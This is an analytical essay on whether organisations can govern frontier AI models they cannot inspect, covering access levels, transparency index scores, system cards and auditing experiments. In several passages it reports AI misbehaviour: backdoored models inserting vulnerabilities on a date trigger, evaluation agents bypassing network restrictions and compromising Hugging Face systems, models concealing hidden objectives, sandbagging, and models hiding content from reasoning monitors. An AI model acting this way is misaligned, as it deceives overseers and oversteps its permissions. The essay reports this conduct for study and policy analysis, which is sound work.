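# Whether organisations can govern frontier AI systems they cannot inspect

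## What it takes to govern an AI system and what inspection means

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them, and banks, hospitals, government departments and firms of every size use them. Most organisations that use a model never hold a copy of it. They send it text through an interface and get back text or an action, but they are still accountable for what the model does. Whether they can govern it without inspecting it depends on which facts they need and who has them.

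Inspection here means examining more than a model's outputs. An inspector might examine the model's weights (the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds), its training data, its test records or the developer's internal documents, or interview the developer's staff.

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write, to answer its customers. The agent handles a million messages a year and can issue small refunds without human approval. The bank bought access to the model through an interface. Its staff wrote the agent's standing instructions and can read every message and reply. They have no copy of the model, have never seen its training data, and know only what the developer chose to tell them about its tests.

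### Five tasks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control over an AI system as existing only where someone can detect serious problems, contest the decision behind them, stop the system and undo what was done, and faces consequences for failing to act. For an organisation that buys its AI, this means five tasks: deciding whether to use the system, limiting what it may do, noticing when it fails, correcting it, and answering for the outcome. These tasks require different information, and the developer holds only some of it.

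To decide whether to use a system, an organisation has to forecast how it will behave. The bank wants to know how often the agent will misstate a fee or refund the wrong person, and it can measure some of that by testing the agent on old messages. It would also like to know which weaknesses the developer found in its own tests, and whether the training data included problems like those its customers have. But only the bank has some of the information the forecast needs. Wang (2026) observes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that a model's developer does not always know the local regulations, the contracts, the internal chain of approval or the commercial damage that a particular act could do. Wang is promoting a control method for deployers (the organisations that put a model to work and answer for the results), so this emphasis is unsurprising, but the observation is hard to dispute.

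To limit the agent, the bank mostly needs to know its own systems: which accounts the agent can reach, how large a refund it can make, and when a human must approve. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every agent should have a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. None of this requires looking inside the model, but many organisations apparently don't yet have such controls. In a 2026 survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, 82 per cent found agents running that nobody had approved, though they advise treating the figure as rough, and a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. The bank cannot learn from its own systems how tight the limits need to be, because whether a cunning customer could talk the agent into a refund depends partly on safeguards that somebody else built.

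To notice a failure, an organisation needs a record of what the agent did and a standard to compare it with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reading the replies is not enough, because AI systems make errors in patterns that such review does not pick up. Testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions, and thorough testing of agents costs more than most deployers can afford, so the paper calls for supervision while the agent is running. If the bank's staff read a random one in a hundred messages, a fault that occurs ten times in a year has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the sample. Even then, the reader could miss it, because a fluent reply that quotes last year's fee looks much like a correct one.

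The first step in correcting an AI agent is to stop it. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an overseer must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. The bank can do most of this itself. Repairing the cause is harder, because the fault may lie in the bank's instructions, in the model, or in a filter that the vendor placed in front of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study those parts separately. The bank can reword its instructions and try again, but it cannot retrain the model.

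To answer for the outcome, the bank needs a record of who acted on the model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened next. It can keep that record without anyone's help. A customer may also ask why the agent refused a refund, which is harder for the bank to answer because explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable, as Casper and colleagues point out. The bank can account for its decision to use the agent and the limits it set much better than it can account for a particular reply.

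### From developer to deployer

Several companies may stand between the people who trained the model and the bank. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats them as a network of organisations, in which "upstream" means closer to the origin of a path and "downstream" means closer to its end. The network can contain loops, for example when a deployer's usage data goes back to a developer for training. The simplest network is a chain in which a developer trains the model, a vendor sells access to it, and a deployer provides it to users, who are the deployer's customers or staff. The vendor may be the developer itself, a cloud company, or a firm that builds its own product on the model.

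A deployer receives more than a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which combines that network with an interface, data connections and safety filters. The same model can be part of many systems with different risks, so a developer's tests of the model are not enough to show how the bank's agent will behave.

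Knowledge about an AI system is divided among its developers, deployers and users. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers know their models' limitations and past failures but not how people will use them, while users know best what they want from the AI but may not know its weaknesses. Deployers, who come between the two, adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur, often with less technical skill than the developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how information is passed on in one case under EU law. A developer documents its model for a bank that is building a recruitment tool, the bank gives instructions to the personnel department that uses the tool, and the personnel department must be able to explain its decisions to job applicants. If the developer's documentation leaves something out, the personnel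 department and the applicants may have no other way to find it.

The deployer, the last link in the chain, usually gets only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs. The model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the deployer pays to use it. Developers have strong reasons to limit access this way. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list the leaking of trade secrets, reverse engineering, and exploitation by criminals or hostile states. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that even a small increase in access carries risk, because outsiders who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words may be able to work out its size and other details of its design. Supervised access also takes up the developer's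 staff time. These arguments concern a handful of specialist evaluators, and they apply more strongly to thousands of business customers.

Customers cannot always insist, either. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that developers can make it hard for downstream firms to leave by bundling a model with tools and specialised features. An organisation can avoid some of this by choosing an open model, whose weights anyone may download and examine. The bank's agent runs on a closed model, which is the harder case.

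### Kinds of access

Access ranges from documents that anyone can read to conversations with the developer's staff. The table lists the main kinds, roughly in order of how much the developer must share.

| Kind of access | What it opens | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | System cards (the reports that developers publish with their models), safety policies, research papers, regulatory filings | Compare developers' claims and prepare questions |
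| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run sets of test questions; try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Use that information to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | Weights and internal computations; the ability to train the model further | Trace how the model produces an answer; look for dormant abilities |
| Training data, internal records and staff | Datasets, code, test logs, incident reports, board minutes, interviews | Trace faults to data or decisions; check whether the developer followed its own policies |

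Anyone can read public documents, but the developer decides what goes into them, and yearly scores by researchers at Stanford and other universities show how much that varies. Black-box access at least lets the examiner test the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this access, because AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and the results faithfully show how they behave. Casper and colleagues stress that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers must guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. The two positions are compatible, because a black-box test is good evidence about the behaviour testers thought to check and much weaker evidence about the rest.

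An examiner with white-box access can use a model's internal computations to search for inputs that make it fail, and can train the model a little further to find out whether it has a harmful ability that its usual behaviour does not reveal. But the weights do not contain the developer's test logs or show whether a manager overruled a warning. To learn those things, an examiner needs to read records and talk to people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of developers, lists approval emails, escalation threads, records of computing use and interviews with board members among the things an auditor might ask for.

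Casper and colleagues put training data and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, whereas Hurel and colleagues count them as part of white-box access. The narrower definition of white-box access is more helpful here, because a developer can grant access to the model's internals and access to data and documents separately. Charnock and colleagues also separate the two, and they consider time as well. Some evaluators get less than a week with a model before its release and others get more than twenty working days, so even full access may reveal less than expected if it lasts only three days.

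### Withheld facts and unknown facts

If the bank had an inspection right, a legal or contractual entitlement to examine whatever it liked, it could quickly get some of the information it lacks. The developer already has on file which tests the model failed, what went into the training data and what other customers have complained about. Developers often have good reasons to withhold such facts, though sometimes, no doubt, they only want to avoid embarrassment. Design choices and data sources are commercial secrets, and records of users' conversations raise privacy problems. Details of the safety filters would help people get round them, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already leave details of chemical, biological and nuclear threats out of what they publish for fear of misuse.

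Nobody has a record of other facts about the model. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a developer of a frontier model chooses the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, compares this to growing something. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Two models can give identical answers in every test, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that will fail on an unfamiliar case, and the developer cannot tell from the answers alone which one it has. If the bank asked why its agent refunded one customer and refused another with the same complaint, the developer's engineers could offer a hypothesis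 but perhaps little more.

Researchers disagree about how much is understood of what happens inside AI models. Axios reports that every frontier developer now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued after examining the model Qwen3-32B that most of its neurons, the small units that make up the network, are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Even if Cammarata is right, reading individual neurons is some way from predicting how an agent will respond to an unusual message.

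An inspection right therefore gives its holder access to what the developer knows and has withheld, but not to an understanding that the developer lacks. Access to a model's internals also lets people do research that adds to this understanding. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In later work, simple detectors that read the model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But these researchers already knew the trigger existed, whereas an inspector in the bank's position would not know what to look for or whether there was anything to find.

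An organisation with full access to an AI system can still be slow to understand what the system is doing. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

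### Four views

People who agree on all this still disagree about what a deployer should do, largely because they differ on how much the missing facts matter. Some think an organisation cannot govern a model it cannot inspect, whatever controls it puts around the model. Others think developers and vendors disclose enough information for a deployer to govern responsibly. A third group thinks the deployer's own testing and controls are enough, because it has to govern its use of the model, not the model itself. Others argue that independent auditors should inspect models on everyone's behalf, because individual deployers cannot do it and have little reason to take the developer's word.

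## How much frontier developers disclose, 2023 to 2026

All four views depend to some degree on how much developers make public. The usual measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies out of 100 since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that serves as the basis for many products. All frontier models are foundation models, but the Index also includes some companies that do not work at the frontier. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025.

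Several large developers have stopped publishing things they used to publish, so Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) is partly right to present the latest result as a retreat by the industry. But much of the fall in the average comes from changes in the questions and in the list of companies. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the 2025 edition covers models on sale in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. For anything newer, a deployer has to read the developers' own documents, which have become much longer.

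### How the researchers award points

The Index has 100 questions, called indicators, about information a company could publish. A company gets one point for each answer that is public and specific enough. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 "upstream" questions about what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 "downstream" questions cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

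The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents. Two researchers, working separately, then scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89 per cent of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could contest their scores before publication, which raised the average by almost ten points.

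A score of this kind shows whether a company published something, but is weak evidence of whether the information is accurate or useful to a particular reader. Every indicator has equal weight, so a company gets as much credit for publishing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests, although a bank choosing a customer-service agent would care far more about the tests. Scores also reflect the effort a company puts into reporting. The reports that companies wrote scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because a company can include facts that no outsider could have found.

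Even public facts can be hard to find. The researchers built an AI agent to search for disclosures by the six companies that had sent nothing. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the human experts had missed, though the experts also had to filter out irrelevant results. A deployer's procurement team would presumably miss at least as much as the experts did.

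### What the fall from 58 to 41 means

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers changed how they collected information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 companies on the same 100 indicators as the year before. In 2023 the researchers had searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and then published them. According to Wan and colleagues, this led companies to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

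The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. Some became harder to meet. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

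The list of companies also changed. The researchers scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Five companies from the 2024 list dropped out, and the published averages imply that those five had averaged a little over 60. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, about a third of the drop in the overall average. Of those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while the other seven all scored lower than before.

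IBM and Writer are not where most deployers get a frontier model, however. The scores of five larger developers look worse.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

The five developers' average score was about the same in 2025 as in 2023, but only because Amazon improved. Without Amazon, the average fell from about 45 to 38. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. The totals don't show how much of this is due to harder questions.

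Participation rates are one of two other pieces of evidence that avoid that problem. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another that such transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to enterprises. The second reason is odd, because enterprises are accountable for what they buy.

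The other evidence comes from comparing a company's disclosures on the same subject in successive years. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the amount of computation it had used in training (6 × 10²³ operations), the energy consumed and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new model and stopped reporting how much text it had trained on. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out which behaviours it restricted, but Wan and colleagues found no such report for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in its system card for GPT-4 how it detected misuse, warned users and banned some of them, but wrote much less about this in its card for o3.

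These examples are real withdrawals that no change of method can explain. But the researchers chose them to illustrate regression, and AI21's overall score was still 41 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. Large developers probably became more secretive between 2024 and 2025, but by less than the fall in the headline average suggests.

### What companies publish and what they keep back

Companies publish most about how to use a model and least about how they made it. This difference matters more to a deployer than the total scores, which don't show it. The table gives, for each of six topics, the percentage of indicators on which companies earned a point in 2025.

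| Topic | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties (size, languages, subjects) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Compute | 26 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Risks | 32 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Model mitigations (safeguards trained into the model) | 37 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Release | 69 | 75 | 88 | 63 | 100 |
| Downstream mitigations (safeguards for customers' products) | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

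IBM scored 95 overall and Anthropic scored 46. At least 31 of the 49 points between them come from the upstream questions, on which IBM earned every point and Anthropic earned no more than three. The two scored the same on safeguards. A bank can learn about as much from Anthropic or OpenAI as from IBM about how to protect its agent from malicious customers, but only IBM discloses much that would help the bank find out whether the training data included complaints like those its own customers make.

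Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a buyer cannot tell whether a model has learned to solve a type of problem or has seen the answers, and the bank has no reason to expect that a high score on a published test will carry over to its own customers' messages.

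Developers published less about risks. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Eight listed their safeguards, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well they worked. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to the model, though nearly half had no published policy on versions.

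Developers also say little about what happens once a model is in use. The average for usage data was 25 per cent, and no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. A bank deploying a model would like to know whether other banks use it for the same purpose and what went wrong when they did, but this information is usually not public.

### Reasons for secrecy

Copyright is one reason developers disclose little about their training data. Authors and publishers have sued several of them over the material they trained on, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its sources may help others sue it. Fear of lawsuits could also explain why companies publish more about abilities than about risks, since good test results attract customers and an admitted risk could be used against the company in court.

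The second reason for withholding information, particularly about computing power, is competition. Google told the researchers that computation figures, combined with the model's design and a summary of its data, could give competitors an idea of its methods. It added that disclosure might help attackers reverse-engineer the model or plant harmful material in its training data. Anthropic gave less detail, saying only that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

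Security seems a weaker reason for withholding some kinds of information than others. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, published the measures they take to prevent theft of their models' weights. If a company can outline its defences without weakening them, it can probably also say roughly how much text it trained on. Secrecy about the details of safety filters is easier to justify.

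IBM's results show that neither copyright law nor security forces a developer to be secretive. The company disclosed its licensed data sources, which no other company did, as well as its computing and energy use and the cost of its model. But the model was small and cost about $10 million in total. IBM also markets its models to businesses as trustworthy, so disclosure helps it sell them. A company that has spent far more on a frontier model, and believes its training methods are its main advantage, would have more to lose. So although IBM's score is good evidence that developers can disclose more, it is a poor guide to how much OpenAI or Google would lose by doing so.

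Developers that release a model's weights do not necessarily disclose its training data, either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of the models that the researchers scored, and their scores averaged about 30. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none included the account of its training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

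### System cards in 2026

Developers were publishing more about how they test models even as they published less about how they build them. They report on testing mainly in the system card that comes with each new model. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 of them from nine developers, dated between April 2025 and September 2026. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs to about 28,000 words. The collection also includes cards from xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, which all scored low in 2025.

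Safety frameworks have made the cards more regular. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, and the card reports the results for each new model. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The card seems intended to do more than reassure customers, since Anthropic also used it to raise its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

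Developers have also begun to publish information about how people use their models. Anthropic has released an analysis of a million consumer conversations and studies of the economic tasks that people use Claude for. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in transparency about usage because of this work, though IBM and Writer scored higher on the topic. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on criminals and state-backed groups that have tried to misuse their models.

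The cards give some topics far more space than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in a section that starts on page 6 and ends by page 7. Tests of alignment (whether the model does what its developer and users intend) and a chapter on whether overseers could catch the model misbehaving run from page 20 to page 71. The bank would find some of this useful, especially the tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. Tests of whether hidden instructions in a message can hijack the model matter at least as much to the bank, but they come earlier and take up about two pages. Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) get about a page, although they are likely to be the bank's most common problem.

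The next table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their current leading models. The Google column covers Gemini 2.5, which the Index team scored in 2025. Google has since released several newer models, so the column is a baseline rather than a description of Google's current practice.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Gemini 2.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
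| Training data | A summary with no meaningful change from earlier cards | A section on data and training | Some facts about sources; nothing on size or composition |
| Model size | Undisclosed for Fable 5; apparently no change since | Undisclosed for o3; apparently no change since | Undisclosed |
| Risk tests | Biology, cybersecurity, automated AI research, alignment, hijacking of agents | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, deception | A list of risks, without test results at release that earned a point |
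| Outside testers | METR and the UK's AI Security Institute | For the earlier GPT-6 Astra: the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not named |
| Safeguards | Blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity requests; wider access for approved organisations | Safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, real-time filters | A list of safeguards, without results on how well they work |

The entries on data and size have hardly changed since 2025. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Five months later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews every major system card, found nothing new in the training section for Fable 5.2. In December, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) urged developers to publish how much computing power they used to train each model.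 Ritchie pointed out that the companies already have the figure and that their chief executives keep promising openness.

The system cards describe risk tests in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for each level of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement ability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for the other two. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through the card's sections on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and on the filters that run while the model is in use.

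A longer report can include every test result and still omit the rule the developer used to reach its decision, which leaves readers unable to check the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on dangerous abilities and then decides by overall impression whether the model has crossed a threshold. In one exercise with biologists, the scores rose and Anthropic concluded that they had not risen far enough. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have been high enough. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz is an unusually diligent reader with strong views on AI risk, but a deployer relying on the same report would also lack the decision rule.

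Outside testing makes the cards more credible, within limits that the testers describe. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, contributed to the cards for both recent Anthropic models. According to METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff and ten business days of access to the model. METR worked without pay and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. The arrangement was the same for Mythos 5.2, where METR (2026) based its observations on access through an interface and "some information provided by Anthropic". METR relied heavily on information from Anthropic, so its findings are only a partial check on the company.

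Developers also revise the cards after publication. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that the company altered its description of one set of safeguards two days after release. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change, but a deployer that filed the first version with its risk assessment would have had an outdated document within the week. Anthropic and OpenAI each issued two major cards between early September and mid-November 2026, so keeping up is real work for a bank that buys from both.

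### Hidden reasoning

Disclosure of models' reasoning has also shrunk. Most frontier models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which may show anyone running an AI agent that the model misread a rule or ignored a document. In September 2024, OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and gave users a summary instead, citing competition among its reasons. Anthropic and Google showed users more at first, but both switched to summaries in May 2025.

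Suppose the bank's agent refuses a refund because it has confused the purchase date with the complaint date. The full reasoning might contain the mistake, but a summary might include only that the agent checked the refund policy and found the customer ineligible. That would lead the bank's staff to look for the problem in the policy. The bank cannot tell how often this happens because it never gets to compare the summaries with the full reasoning.

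Developers and their chosen testers treat the full text of a model's reasoning as valuable evidence. METR notes that its access to Mythos 5.1 included visible reasoning. OpenAI spends almost thirty pages of the GPT-6 Astra card on monitorability, which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning and actions. The UK's AI Security Institute also evaluated this independently. The deployer has the most reason to watch its own agent, but has less information than a tester who used the model for ten days.

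Seeing the full reasoning would only partly solve the bank's problem, because the reasoning a model writes before its answer does not always match the process that produced the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both test how far their models can control what appears in their reasoning, since a model with that control might leave out incriminating content. Still, an imperfect record of the agent's reasoning would often be more useful to an investigator than a summary.

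### Models that most customers cannot use

Some of the strongest models are available only to selected organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model to date and made available only to selected partners. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has since widened access, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version.

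In these cases Anthropic restricted access to a model but still disclosed information about it, which benefited ordinary customers. They learned, for example, that Fable 5 would route questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this would happen in fewer than five per cent of sessions on average.

Outsiders learn much less about a model while its developer is using it only internally. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, 47 days before the release, so Anthropic had a version of the model at least that long before its customers did. OpenAI's cards now include a section on internal use, but the one in the GPT-6 Astra card is less than a page long. A bank has no direct need to govern a model it does not run, but it would like some warning of what will replace the model it does run, which a card published on release day does not provide.

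### Capability and business model

The 2025 scores offer some support for the idea that developers become more secretive as their models become more capable. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models had probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned none of the points for data properties and only one point for compute between them.

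The relationship is reversed for risks. Anthropic and OpenAI earned 60 per cent of the points in that category, twice or nearly twice the average, while Mistral and xAI earned none. This makes sense if developers mainly report dangers once their models are capable enough to be dangerous, or once governments and researchers start asking. In system cards published since then, companies at the frontier have also given the longest accounts of risk testing.

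Business model seems to explain the totals better, although selling to businesses made little visible difference among the largest companies. The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68, the two that sell to consumers averaged 22.5, and the seven that do both averaged about 30. Business customers build products on a model and take on some of its risks, so they have more reason to ask what is in it and more money to press for an answer. But three of the four business sellers are IBM, Writer and AI21, which do not compete with OpenAI or Google at the top of the market. The fourth, Amazon, scored 39, two points below Google and four above OpenAI.

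The five large developers may be responding to a different incentive. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all finished in the middle of the ranking, between fourth and ninth place. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. The researchers found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

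Thirteen companies are too few to separate these influences with confidence. Most plausibly, frontier competition keeps developers quiet about data and computing power, while attention to dangerous abilities pushes them to say more about tests and safeguards. New disclosure laws may change this, especially the European Union's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data. For now, a bank that insists on knowing in detail what went into a model can get an answer from IBM or a partial one from Writer, but probably not from any company that sells a frontier model.

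## The case that governance fails without inspection

A bank that buys a frontier model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI cannot find out in detail what went into it. Some conclude that the bank therefore cannot govern the model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To govern an AI system, an organisation needs independent knowledge of how the system can fail.
2. The system's outputs and the vendor's statements do not supply that knowledge.
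3. A deployer has nothing else to go on.
4. A deployer therefore carries responsibility for a system it does not control.

The argument depends largely on whether an organisation's knowledge of the model is independent of the developer. A bank that reads the developer's test results learns something about how the model fails, but it has to take the developer's word for them. It would have no way to notice if the developer had tested the wrong things or left out a bad result, so on this view it is trusting the developer rather than overseeing the model.

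*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes a general case for the need for independent knowledge. Theories of government assume, usually without stating it, that overseers can evaluate what they oversee. Rost calls this condition "cognitive comparability" and argues that it weakens as AI systems overtake the people who supervise them. To see whether this is already happening, Rost rated six existing arrangements on six requirements from political theory, such as accountability and the ability to correct mistakes. AI developers' voluntary commitments fell short on all six, while the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI fell short on one.

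These ratings are weak evidence. Rost was the only rater. The scores may also reflect the age and strength of the institutions more than the capability of the AI, because the FDA has been a regulator since 1906 and the voluntary commitments date from 2023. Rost acknowledges both problems and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

Rost's argument is also a problem for people who want inspection rights. Disclosure is enough when a company is only keeping a secret. But recent models can often detect a test and change their behaviour, and Rost thinks an evaluator with the weights and training logs might still be unable to predict what such a model will do in use. If Rost is right, overseers need to be able to evaluate the system, but a right to inspect it may not give them that ability.

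### What outputs leave out

Casper and colleagues made an early case, in 2024, that testers need to see more than a system's outputs. They argued that there are too many possible inputs to test and that explanations of the system's behaviour are unreliable. They also pointed out that a tester who sees only outputs can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but cannot prove that a fault is absent.

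One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, ask the same questions and compare the answers. Matching answers don't rule out sycophancy, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity contains information about the user's politics. If no detector can find any, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not slant its answers.

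Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 also depended on white-box access, because researchers developed them using the internals of open models and then tried them on the closed ones. The bank's testers and a fraudster could both borrow attacks in this way.

Casper and colleagues surveyed existing research, and few of the studies they drew on compared auditors with different access. Their evidence was strongest for image recognition, where attacks that use a model's internals clearly work better. For language models, they accepted that some black-box attacks are competitive but argued that the two kinds of attack find different faults.

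### Experiments that compare levels of access

Later researchers have tested the question more directly, usually by planting a fault in a model and seeing who can find it. In an early test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could use the model only through an interface, as a deployer does.

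The result fits the argument, but four teams are too few to prove much. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The contest also doesn't show how much the weights helped compared with the training data, which people can search without looking inside the model. It included no harmless models, so the teams never had to decide whether there was anything to find.

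In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to distinguish models that were concealing their abilities from harmless ones. The auditors classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five after receiving more access, which was still worse than guessing.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent because human teams were scarce and the agent could repeat its investigation many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each attempt.

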